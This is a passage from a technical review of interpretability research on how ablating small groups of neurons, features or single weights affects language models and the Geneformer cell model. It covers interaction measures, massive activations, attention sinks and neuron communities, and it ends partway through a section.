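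The model in question is Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity data from about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov ablated features, which are patterns of activity that a second network (a sparse autoencoder) extracts from the model's internal state. He chose eight groups of three features, most of them from a single biological process such as cell division, and ablated every combination within each group. He measured the effect d on features in the model's layer 17 as the average change divided by its standard deviation, and compared the joint effect with the sum:

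R = |d(ABC)| / ( |d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)| )

A ratio of 1 means the effects add. The average ratio was 0.59 for groups that came from a single process, and the median for pairs in earlier tests was 0.74. Of 5,000 measured effects on layer-17 features, 4,703 were subadditive and 7 were superadditive.

Kendiukhov suggests that each feature carries a redundant copy of the same information. But if any one copy were enough, ablating one would do little and ablating all of them would do a lot, so the ratio of the group's effect to the sum of the individual effects would be well above 1. The neurons in the 1B Llama model show this pattern, with ratios in excess loss of 1.6 to 1.8 for pairs, 3.9 to 4.5 for triples and 126 for all four.

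A series arrangement fits the Geneformer results better. Three equally important units in a strict series would have a ratio of 1/2 for pairs and 1/3 for triples, while three independent units would have a ratio of 1 for both. The measured ratios lie between these values. The three features in each group also come from layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier ones can affect the later ones.

In a companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) found connections of this kind by ablating features one at a time and recording which later features changed. Ablating a DNA-damage feature in layer 0 strongly reduced a similar feature in layer 5 (d = −3.84), and ablating the layer-5 feature reduced a cell-division feature in layer 17 (d = −2.66). Ablating the layer-0 feature also affected layer 17 (d = −2.30). Because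 ablating the layer-0 feature already weakens the layer-5 feature, ablating the layer-5 feature as well should add less.

These results do not prove that the eight groups work in series. A floor effect could produce the same results, because a layer-17 feature that has already fallen to zero cannot fall further. Measuring how active the layer-5 and layer-11 features remain with the layer-0 feature off would help distinguish the two explanations.

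The companion paper also uses the word "redundant" differently. In 80% of the links found in its main experiment on Geneformer, ablating the earlier feature reduced the later one. Kendiukhov takes this to mean that features mostly carry necessary information "rather than redundant information". So one paper describes the model as massively redundant and the other describes it as mostly non-redundant, although their measurements are compatible.

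### An index of non-decomposability

Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, build the sign of the interaction into their measure. They work with computer simulations of the fruit fly's nervous system and ask which neurons a simulation needs for a given task. For neurons i and j, with a set A already removed, they define

γ(i, j | A) = D(A) + D(A, i, j) − D(A, i) − D(A, j)

where D is the damage to the task. A positive γ means that removing both neurons does more additional harm than the two separate removals would suggest. A negative γ means that the harm overlaps. Their non-decomposability index is the average of γ over pairs, with negative values counted as zero. An additive circuit scores 0.

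Counting only positive values makes sense if the aim is to find neurons that look dispensable when ablated one at a time. An average of absolute values would give a high score to both parallel copies and units in series, but single ablations miss only the copies. The paper's wording is less precise than its formula, because it uses "jointly required" both for pairs in which each neuron is dispensable alone and for pairs in which removing either one destroys the function.

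Mahdavi and colleagues' main example is a simulation of walking with 4,604 neurons, in which earlier researchers had found a sufficient circuit of 148. Besides the input and the motor neurons, that circuit contains only three neurons, numbered 277, 617 and 1167. Mahdavi and colleagues report γ = −0.89 for 277 and 617, which suggests that these two act in series. They report weak negative values for the other two pairs and a third-order term of +0.058 for all three neurons together. They conclude that interactions between pairs describe the circuit almost completely.

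Another of their results seems to contradict this. Removing any one, any two or all three of these neurons from the 148-neuron circuit caused the same damage, 0.912, compared with 0.017 for the whole circuit. By their formula, γ should then be about −0.9 for all three pairs, and the third-order term should be about +0.9, as in an AND system. Perhaps they measured the interactions in the full network, where neuron 86 can partly replace neuron 1167. Mahdavi and colleagues warn that an earlier version of their code had a sign error and that others should reproduce the values before relying on their size.

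The choice of A matters just as much for the Llama neurons. For neurons 0 and 1 of the 1B model, γ is 0.036 with nothing else ablated and 10.95 with neurons 2 and 3 already ablated. An index calculated only from the intact model would average 0.030 over the six pairs and miss nearly all of the collapse. Conditional co-ablation, which tests components in an already damaged model, avoids this problem if the right components were ablated first.

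### What cheaper tests miss

Measuring every interaction term for n neurons takes 2ⁿ − 1 ablations, plus a run of the intact model. That is 15 ablations for four neurons, 1,023 for the ten that Qin and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B, and 8.4 million for the 23 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The number of ablations grows at the same rate when testing subsets on a single behaviour.

High-order terms also accumulate measurement error. If every measurement has an independent error of the same size, the error of the highest-order term grows with the square root of the number of measurements. For ten neurons, it is about 32 times the error of a single measurement. The four-way term in the 1B model is large enough that this error doesn't matter, but a term of 0.1 in a group of ten could easily be noise.

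Testing only single neurons and pairs is much cheaper, at 276 ablations for 23 neurons. The four Llama neurons show the risk. The table gives the perplexity one would predict for the 1B model with all four off, after measuring everything up to a given order:

| Largest subsets measured | Predicted perplexity with all four off |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | 19.6 |
| Pairs | 23.4 |
| Triples | 38.3 |
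| All four (actual) | 1,585,571 |

Even someone who had tested every pair and triple would have expected the model to still work fairly well. In a pure OR system of four units, all the lower terms are exactly zero, so testing smaller groups would give no warning. Mahdavi and colleagues recognise the same problem for triples and recommend searching directly for those whose pairs show little interaction.

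Pairwise tests are common nonetheless. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) calculates interaction terms for attention heads and then prunes the heads with the lowest Shapley values, but it leaves out interactions among more than two heads. Its terms come from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns (a measure of how varied they are), so they are not directly comparable with ablation damage. But applying the same cut-off to the four neurons in the 1B model would give values between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with about 2.85 from the full formula, and would suggest that removing any of the four does little damage.

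*Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested pairs of feed-forward neurons, including 184 pairs drawn from the 30 highest-ranked neurons in Llama-3.2-3B. On each of 16 prompts, it added up the pair interactions and compared the total with the "deficit" of the single-neuron effects. The correlation was only 0.20, and the paper concludes that the interactions are noise and that an additive ranking is a good first approximation. With so few prompts, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. The test also covered only pairs from different layers, and it could not have detected four-way interactions, which dominate in the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

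Random samples, especially small ones, rarely include every member of a critical group. Mahdavi and colleagues had this problem even with pairs, finding an interaction of exactly zero in all 24 random pairs from the walking simulation. But a random half of 100 candidate neurons contains all four members of a particular group about 6% of the time. If ablating the other candidates does little damage, a few dozen ablations of this size are likely to reveal that a critical group exists, and switching neurons back on one at a time will then find it. Ablating neurons in random orders, as researchers do to estimate Shapley values, also works because each order eventually ablates the whole group.

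A simple formula shows how completely gradients miss an effect that needs all four neurons. Let x₁ to x₄ be the fractions by which four neurons have been turned down, from 0 (fully on) to 1 (fully off), and suppose the damage is

v = c × x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × x₄

In the intact model every x is 0, so the first, second and third derivatives are all zero. Only the fourth derivative, taken once with respect to each neuron's x, is nonzero. Real neurons also have small individual effects, so their gradients are not exactly zero, but those gradients carry no information about the four-way term.

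Averaging gradients over a whole path works better. If the path turns all four neurons down together, each x equals t as t goes from 0 to 1, and the gradient for each neuron is c × t³. The average of this gradient along the path is c/4, which equals the neuron's Shapley value in this example. But if the path leaves even one neuron fully on, that neuron's x stays at 0 and the other three get an attribution of zero.

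## Large activations as a cause of collapse

In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, nearly all the damage appears only when all four critical neurons are off. This may be because the four neurons jointly maintain a very large activation. Later layers might work normally as long as any one of the neurons keeps that activation large, and fail when the activation disappears.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes values in the residual stream that are thousands of times larger than most of the others. These massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates, usually at only a few tokens such as the first, and they hardly change from one text to another.

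### How a few units produce a massive activation

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations arise at a single layer in each model, across different model sizes and families. The residual stream then carries the large values to later layers.

Within that layer, the feed-forward block produces the massive activation. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a single coordinate of the block's input controls whether the activation appears. This coordinate is always the same in a given model, and its value must be very large, or in some models very negative, to trigger the activation.

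The gated design of the block explains how this can happen. Let z be the value of the controlling coordinate. A hidden unit multiplies two numbers, and if z is large enough to dominate both, they are roughly SiLU(a × z) and b × z, where a and b are the unit's weights. When a × z is strongly positive, SiLU barely changes it, so the unit's activation is close to

a × b × z²

Doubling z therefore makes the activation about four times as large. The few units that respond most strongly come to dominate the block's output. Mao and colleagues show that this output approaches a mixture of a few columns of the down projection. Those columns have large entries in the same few coordinates, so the massive activation appears there.

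### What normalisation does to a very large value

One very large coordinate dominates the root mean square by which RMSNorm divides each token's vector. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from a real model. Suppose a vector has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest equal to 1. Leaving out the learned constants, the divisor is

√((1,000² + 4,095) / 4,096) ≈ 15.7

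After normalisation, the large coordinate is 63.9 and each of the others is 0.064. If the large coordinate is only 250 before normalisation, the divisor falls to 4.03 and the normalised value is still 62.0. This value cannot exceed 64, the square root of 4,096. The original value has to fall to about 37 before the normalised value halves. If the large coordinate is zero, the divisor is about 1 and each of the others grows about sixteenfold, from 0.064 to 1.

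*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. Each block normalises its input vector, so its computation depends far more on the vector's direction than on its length, and one coordinate can grow very large without much changing what the next block computes.

This could explain why one surviving neuron has nearly the same effect as four. Suppose four neurons each add 250 to the same coordinate. The table also shows an alternative where each neuron keeps a separate coordinate at 1,000.

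| Neurons left on | Same coordinate: large value | Same coordinate: each other value | Separate coordinates: each large value | Separate coordinates: each other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.9 | 0.064 | 32.0 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 63.8 | 0.085 | 36.9 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 63.5 | 0.127 | 45.2 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 62.0 | 0.248 | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Both arrangements change slowly until the last neuron is ablated, much as perplexity does in the two small Llama models. If the neurons share a coordinate, a single remaining neuron still gives later layers the same large value. If they use separate coordinates, a single remaining neuron still keeps the small values small, but a later layer that reads one of the lost coordinates gets nothing from it.

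Comparing the critical neurons' coordinate numbers can show which arrangement applies. An output coordinate of the down projection writes only to the residual coordinate with the same number, so critical neurons of this kind share a coordinate only if they have the same number in different layers. Qin and colleagues plot only the layers of their critical neurons, but anyone who runs their published code could compare the numbers. The numbers should also match the coordinates of known massive activations. In the Llama model that *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) examines, these are coordinates 788, 1384 and 4062.

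### From a large value to an attention sink

Normalisation treats each token separately, so if the massive activation occurs only at the first token, removing it makes the other coordinates grow sixteenfold only at that token. The whole text can fail only if attention carries the damage to the other tokens.

The likely link between large activations and collapse is the attention sink, which Xiao, Tian and colleagues described in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2024). A sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. Sinks arise partly because a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to add. In that case, it can put its weight on a token that contributes little to its output.

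*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax attention needs a sink for tasks in which a head should act only after a trigger appears. In a small four-layer model, at least one head in every layer had a strong sink. A comparable model using ReLU attention, where the weights need not sum to one, had none.

Massive activations can support sinks because they make the first token easy to recognise. After normalisation, a token with a massive activation has a few large coordinates and the rest are close to zero, so its vector is nearly the same in every text, and heads can learn to give it a high score. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes these near-constant vectors as a stable basis for sinks.

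Softmax adds another threshold. In the same example, suppose a head compares 100 tokens and gives the first a score of 10 and the other 99 a score of 0. The first token receives 99.6% of the attention. If its score is proportional to the large coordinate after normalisation, cutting the coordinate from 1,000 to 250 before normalisation lowers the score only to 9.7 and the share to 99.4%. Removing the coordinate lowers the score to 0 and the share to 1%. The head then spreads the rest of its attention over the other 99 tokens, which had received almost none, and adds their content to the residual stream. If many heads do this at every position, the whole model could easily fail.

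*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) gives the most direct evidence that attention sinks depend on massive activations. In LLaMA3 8B, removing the first feed-forward block's output at the beginning-of-sequence token prevented sinks from forming at any layer. The token vectors also stayed more varied, with an entropy of about 0.5 bits, whereas entropy falls to 0.02 bits in the intact model. However, this intervention removes a block's entire output at one token, which is much more than a handful of hidden units.

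The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear is also consistent with the activations being a cause. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. The paper also reports experiments that held the three largest coordinates at zero or at their median in every layer, and concludes that the direction of causation depends on the architecture.

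Sinks can form in other ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces that model's sinks to three parts that work together: a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward block's treatment of position information, and the structure of the key projection. Disrupting any one of them weakens, removes or moves the sink. But each part is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks, so no single mechanism explains all sinks.

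*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found that the overall geometry of the token vectors also influences sinks. This geometry changes two or three layers before a sink appears, and altering it changes whether one forms later.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* argues that massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together because of incidental design choices. Changes to the architecture or training can suppress either one without hurting performance. A language model can therefore do without massive activations if it is trained that way from the start, but removing them from an existing model may still cause damage, because its later layers were trained with them present.

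It is also unclear why training produces massive activations. One proposal is that they help control the gradients that training uses to adjust the weights. When normalisation divides by a large number in the forward pass, it also shrinks the gradient that passes back through it, so *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* calls large values useful as well as tolerable. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) likewise suggests that massive activations regulate the gradients that build up at the first token. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, link them to resistance against small, deliberately harmful changes to the input, but write that the reasons for massive activations and their consequences "are not yet well understood".

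### Turning the critical neurons down

A scaling experiment by Qin and colleagues allows a partial test of this account. In two models of about 70 billion parameters, they multiplied the activations of the critical neurons by a factor, where 1 leaves them alone and 0 ablates them. The table compares the resulting perplexity with the effect of the same factor on the large coordinate of 1,000 in the illustration:

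| Factor | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Illustration: large value | Illustration: each other value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,296 | 12.5 | 64.0 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 5.54 | 7.97 | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| 0.8 | 5.52 | 7.90 | 63.8 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 | 9.91 | 63.5 | 0.127 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 | 62.6 | 0.209 |
| 0 | 3.85 million | 21,948 | 0 | 1.0 |
| −1 | 25.8 | 126 | −63.9 | 0.064 |
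| −5 | 189 | 401 | −64.0 | 0.013 |

The result at half strength fits this explanation well. If damage grew in proportion to the missing activation, halving the activations would cause half the excess loss of full ablation, or about 6.7 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The actual excess loss is 0.09. As in the illustration, halving a very large value barely affects the model.

The effect of reversing the activations' signs is also evidence that normalisation contributes to the collapse. Reversal moves each activation twice as far from its usual value as zeroing does, but does far less harm, raising perplexity only to 25.8. RMSNorm squares every coordinate before averaging, so −1,000 gives the same divisor as 1,000 and the small values stay small.

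But the effect of sign reversal is hard to reconcile with the attention-sink part of the account. If a head's score for the first token depends on the large coordinate, reversing that coordinate turns a score of 10 into −10, and the sink disappears just as it does under zeroing. The damage should then be comparable, but zeroing raises perplexity to about 150,000 times its level under reversal. Either reversal leaves most sinks in place, or losing the sinks does not cause most of the damage.

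The collapse at a factor of 0.3 is also hard to explain. Reducing the factor from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the normalised large value in the illustration only from 63.5 to 62.6, but it raises perplexity in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 6.09 to 2,194. Something other than the simple normalisation curve must have a threshold between these two factors.

That threshold could lie in the controlling coordinate that Mao and colleagues identified. If the critical neurons feed that coordinate, reducing them to 0.3 might leave it too weak to trigger the massive activation. Reversing the coordinate's sign should also prevent the massive activation, because the trigger works in only one direction. If the critical neurons instead write the large value themselves, the account explains the sign reversal but not the collapse at 0.3. If they trigger it from an earlier layer, the account explains the collapse at 0.3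 but not the sign reversal. The set could also contain neurons of both kinds.

The results for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct also give some evidence against the idea that its seven neurons add equal shares to one coordinate. By the tenfold rule, the model still worked with six of them ablated. With equal shares, the remaining neuron would supply about 14% of the total, so scaling all seven to 0.3, which keeps 30%, should do less damage. Instead, it raises perplexity almost 400-fold. The neurons' contributions could still simply add together if the remaining neuron supplied well over 30% of the total, although it ranks last of the seven.

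A cleaner version of this test would use Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, because the results of ablating every subset of its four neurons are known. If the four neurons contribute equally to one coordinate, scaling all their activations to 0.25 of their original values should have about the same effect as ablating any three, which does not cause collapse.

Amplifying by a factor of 5 gives mixed results. It hardly changes the normalised large value in the illustration, and it does only modest damage to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, where Qin and colleagues scaled three neurons. It does much more damage to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where they scaled seven. Perhaps some of the additional neurons do something unrelated to a massive activation.

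### Replacing activations with a constant

Massive activations hardly vary between texts, so critical neurons that produce them might act as a constant bias. If so, replacing their activations with typical values should do little harm, even though zeroing them makes the model collapse.

Ji and colleagues replaced the activation of each keystone neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a constant, either its average over a whole response or its value at the first generated token. They tested constants taken separately from a general knowledge question, a mathematics problem, a coding task and a multilingual task. Keystone neurons tend to have large average activations that vary little between tokens, yet the model scored zero on all four benchmarks with every set of constants, just as it did when the neurons were zeroed. Ji and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the precise activation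 at each token.

This result counts against the idea that keystone neurons supply one constant for every token. It is weaker evidence about massive activations, because the constants came from generated text, whereas a massive activation usually occurs at the first token of the input. If Ji and colleagues also applied the constants to the input, they would have replaced any massive activation there with an ordinary value, so collapse would be expected under the massive-activation account. If they changed only the generated tokens, the first token kept its usual value and the collapse must have had another cause. The paper's description, "during generation", could mean either.

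The keystone search looks only at generated tokens, so it could easily miss neurons that are active only at the first input token. Another difference suggests that keystone neurons and Qin and colleagues' critical neurons are not the same. In two Qwen2.5 models, even fairly small changes to the strength of the keystone neurons sharply lowered benchmark scores, whereas halving the strength of the critical neurons barely affected the two 70B models. The models and scores differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

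Ji and colleagues also replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised perplexity on C4 to an average of 3,647, compared with 522 when they zeroed the neurons. An incorrect signal can therefore do more damage than no signal, as Li and Janson's idea of spoofing would suggest.

### Was normalisation really unaffected?

Evidence from Qin and colleagues seems to rule out any role for normalisation. In three small models, they masked the critical neurons, calculated the change in "RMSNorm" at each layer, and averaged it over all layers. The average was exactly zero in every model and at every level of numerical precision.

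How to interpret the reported average change of zero depends on which quantity was measured, and the paper's formula leaves that open. It could be RMSNorm's learned constants, which are stored weights that masking cannot change, or the root mean square of the vector after division, which is always about 1. The relevant quantity is the root mean square before division. An average change of exactly zero in that quantity would be very surprising, because masking these neurons makes the models collapse and so must change the vectors somewhere. The zeros probably describe something that could not have changed, in which case they are not evidence for or against the account.

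Qin and colleagues also removed normalisation from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at a time while the critical neurons were masked. Perplexity stayed between about 67,000 and 3.8 million, and they conclude that unstable normalisation does not cause the collapse. But normalisation in the other layers was intact, and removing it from a trained model is probably harmful in itself, so the high perplexity is weak evidence about what caused the original collapse.

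### A direct test

Qin and colleagues suggest that the critical neurons they identified may be connected to attention sinks, but they leave the question for future work. Nobody appears to have tested the connection directly since then.

A good test would repeat the 15 subset ablations in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct while also recording the size of the largest coordinate at the first token and the share of attention that this token receives. If the hypothesis is right, both should stay fairly normal for the 14 smaller subsets and fall sharply when all four neurons are ablated.

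The next step would be to leave all four neurons off and restore only the massive activation at the first token. If perplexity returned to normal, the neurons would matter almost entirely because they support that activation. If perplexity stayed high, losing the activation could not fully explain the collapse.

### Single weights that disable a model

In some models, a massive activation depends on a single weight rather than a group of neurons. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traced large activations to individual entries in down-projection matrices, which it called super weights. A super weight multiplies one hidden unit's activation, and the product is added to one residual coordinate. Zeroing one super weight can raise perplexity by orders of magnitude.

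Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment using the positions Yu and colleagues published. ARC-Easy consists of four-option science questions, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | ARC-Easy before | ARC-Easy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
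| OLMo-7B | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.1 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.4 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

All five models suffered severe damage. Qin and colleagues distinguish their work from that of Yu and colleagues by writing that ablating single weights only reduces accuracy. But these results show that the damage can be just as complete, and in Mistral-7B, zeroing one weight was enough to cause it.

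The Llama-3-8B result is less clear, because Subramanian and colleagues zeroed three weights together. Zeroing any one of them might be enough to make the model fail, or it might fail only when all three are zeroed. Some of the evidence that single weights are decisive could therefore be evidence of collective collapse.

Subramanian and colleagues had no published super weight positions for five other models, so they zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections instead. This had no effect. Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity stayed at 11.96, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was also unaffected, although its largest weights (1.20) are bigger than OLMo-1B's (0.83). A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance. These models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for spikes in the activations rather than for large weights.

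In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, masking any one of the four critical neurons does little, even though it also removes the effect of every weight that feeds into that neuron. None of the four is therefore likely to contain a weight that the model cannot work without. Models may differ in how many components separately support their large activations, with one in Mistral-7B and four in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

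### One channel in LLaDA-8B

The contrast is even clearer between LLaDA-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have nearly the same architecture. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked tokens over several rounds, whereas Llama-3.1-8B writes one token after another. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) removed the channel with the largest activation from each model. Without channel 3848, LLaDA-8B's accuracy on a small set of mathematics problems fell from 83% to zero. When asked about the price of some glasses, it just repeated the word "buy". Removing channel 291 from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy only from 83% to 79%.

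Two unusual features of LLaDA-8B's channel fit the normalisation account. The channel is up to five times as large as the next largest, so no other channel can easily take its place in the divisor. It is also large at every token through the first half of the layers, while outliers in ordinary language models are usually limited to a few tokens. Removing it should therefore disturb normalisation throughout the text, even without an attention sink to spread the damage. Conzelmann and colleagues compare the channel to a constant bias but don't report replacing it with a constant.

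In Llama-3.1-8B, the five largest channels are of similar size, and a different one dominates in almost every layer. Removing one leaves several others that keep the divisor large, as with the separate coordinates in the illustration. Channel 291 may not carry a massive activation, since the Llama model in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* had its massive activations in other coordinates. Removing Llama's largest channels together would show whether the model collapses when it loses several of them, as LLaDA-8B does when it loses one.

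The difference probably comes from training. Conzelmann and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models identically except for the objective, and they attribute the layer behaviour they found in LLaDA-8B to the diffusion objective.

### Important channels with ordinary activations

A model can also collapse after losing units whose activations are not especially large. Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, scored each hidden unit of the feed-forward blocks by how strongly the loss should respond to its removal:

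score = ½ × average of (activation × gradient)²

The average runs over the tokens of a sample text. The top 1% of units in each layer are called supernodes. Llama-3.1-8B has 144 of them per layer, or about 4,600 in total. In the median layer, supernodes account for 58.7% of the total score. They overlap only weakly with the units with the largest activations.

When Cherilyn and Safaai removed half of all hidden units, including the supernodes, perplexity rose from 6.2 to more than 800,000. Removing the same number of units but sparing the supernodes did far less damage, and the best version of their method reached a perplexity of 42.6. Looking for large activations is therefore not the only way to find units that a model depends on.

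This result still involves thousands of neurons, removed along with many others, so it does not show whether any one supernode is decisive or whether losing a small group of them would disable the model. Supernodes also seem to be a different kind of unit from the critical neurons. When Cherilyn and Safaai calculated the scores on different kinds of text, such as code or scientific papers, the resulting sets shared only about 6% of their members on average, whereas the search by Qin and colleagues kept returning the same neurons.

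Cherilyn and Safaai found units in the layer after the supernodes that mainly read the coordinates the supernodes write to. These units matter more when less of the network is left. Removing them first worked slightly better than choosing units by score alone when half of all hidden units were removed, but much worse when 70% were removed, giving a perplexity of 1,221 instead of 629.

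## Small groups of neurons behind one specific behaviour

Ablating a few neurons can also remove a single ability, such as recalling one fact or choosing the right verb form, while the model still writes fluent text. The ability could disappear all at once, as coherent output does in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, or fade as more of the neurons behind it are ablated.

Early work on factual knowledge found signs of both partial and collective loss. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) identified about four neurons per fact. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, so a typical fact became less likely but did not disappear. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) looked for "degenerate" groups, in which suppressing the whole group significantly lowers the probability of the fact but suppressing any proper subset does not. This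 is close to the definition of a minimal set, although a significant drop need not abolish the fact. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extended the idea from pairs of neurons to larger groups. Both papers show that collective loss of a fact can occur, but they provide little evidence about how common it is because they searched for exactly this kind of group.

### How to find a neuron community

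*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* begins without any behaviour in mind. Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for hidden units in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly matter together, and only then asked what each group does. They worked in four steps:

1. **Score the neurons.** On each of ten million prompts, they took the model's most likely next token and multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of that token's log-probability. They kept the five neurons with the largest scores in each layer.
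2. **Link them.** They connected two neurons if both appeared among the top scorers for the same prompts far more often than their separate frequencies would predict.
3. **Group them.** A clustering algorithm divided this network into communities, at six levels of coarseness. Shilov and colleagues set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which scored highly on more than a fifth of all prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.
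4. **Test them.** They ablated the communities on ten million new prompts.

To measure the effect of an ablation, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before (p) and after (q):

divergence = Σ p(token) × ln( p(token) / q(token) )

The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a token and ablation cuts that token's probability to 1%, the divergence is 4.6.

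A community passes on a given prompt if it meets three conditions. It must be jointly necessary, meaning that zeroing its neurons causes a divergence of at least 0.7. It must be sufficient within its layers, meaning that zeroing all the other feed-forward neurons there, apart from the always-on ones, causes a divergence of at most 0.2. Zeroing everything in those layers except the always-on neurons must also cause a divergence of at least 0.7, because otherwise any group would look sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction.

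Communities passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, and in four or more layers on 8.7%. Communities with shuffled members passed in at least one layer on about 3%. On the roughly 90% of prompts where no community passed, the model may rely on larger sets of neurons, or the search may have missed the right group.

The results depended heavily on how neurons were scored. When Shilov and colleagues ranked neurons by activation size alone, the resulting communities did no better than shuffled ones. Lu and colleagues used large activations to find neurons whose ablation disables a whole model, but activation size seems to be a poor guide to the neurons behind one behaviour.

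The effects of removing a community are often narrow. These examples give the model's most likely next word, with its probability:

| What the community does | Neurons | End of the prompt | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes words that begin with a vowel | 6 | "Diagnostic services play an" | essential (75%) | crucial (33%) |
| Selects "is" or "are" | 9 | "into five envelopes so that there" | are (100%) | is (65%) |
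| Copies a name from earlier text | 7 | "camouflages as Delta.exe should check the" | Delta (100%) | location (85%) |
| Adds numbers | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three (88%) | four (65%) |
| Holds back the word "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) | fractions (74%) |

Each of these models still predicts a sensible kind of word but gets the grammar, the name or the sum wrong, so none of them has collapsed.

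### Six neurons that act after "an"

The six neurons in the first row act once "an" is already in the text, making the next word more likely to begin with a vowel. They do not determine whether the model writes "a" or "an", which may depend on other neurons. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* reported a single neuron in that older model that was crucial for predicting "an".

Shilov and colleagues tested the six neurons on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Ablating them caused a median divergence of 4.99, whereas ablating six random neurons changed most predictions very little. When they kept these six neurons and the four always-on neurons but zeroed the other 86,006 in the same layers, the median divergence was only 0.053.

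Zeroing everything in the six layers except the always-on neurons caused a divergence of 3.15, which is less than the divergence from ablating the six neurons alone. The other neurons in those layers therefore don't seem to act as a backup, and on balance they make the prediction worse once the six are gone.

The team then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. They kept the other feed-forward neurons in the six layers off throughout, except the always-on ones, so these results describe redundancy within the group rather than in the intact model. Each of the six neurons is in a different layer (2, 5, 8, 12, 13 or 14), so the layer number identifies it. The last column comes from a simple model explained below.

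| Neurons left on | Mean divergence | Additive votes |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All but 14 | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 | 0.20 |
| All but 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Only 14 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.57 |

The layer-14 neuron is the strongest by itself. Switching it on when all six are off lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But ablating any one of the six while the other five stay on changes almost nothing.

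On the divergence scale, this is strongly superadditive. Each single ablation adds about 0.01 at most, so the additive prediction with all six off is only about 0.12. But the damage builds more gradually than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where ablating the last of the four neurons does about 97% of the damage in every order. Here, if the layer-14, layer-5 and layer-12 neurons are ablated first, almost half of the total damage occurs while the other three are still on. If the layer-5 and layer-14 neurons are ablated last, the first four ablations do almost nothing and the final one does 86% of the damage. An experimenter who tried only the second order could easily mistake this group for an OR system.

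### Why the strongest neuron is dispensable

Shilov and colleagues describe the pattern as redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace each other. Their results also fit a simpler account, in which the neurons' contributions add up and the apparent redundancy comes from how softmax turns scores into probabilities.

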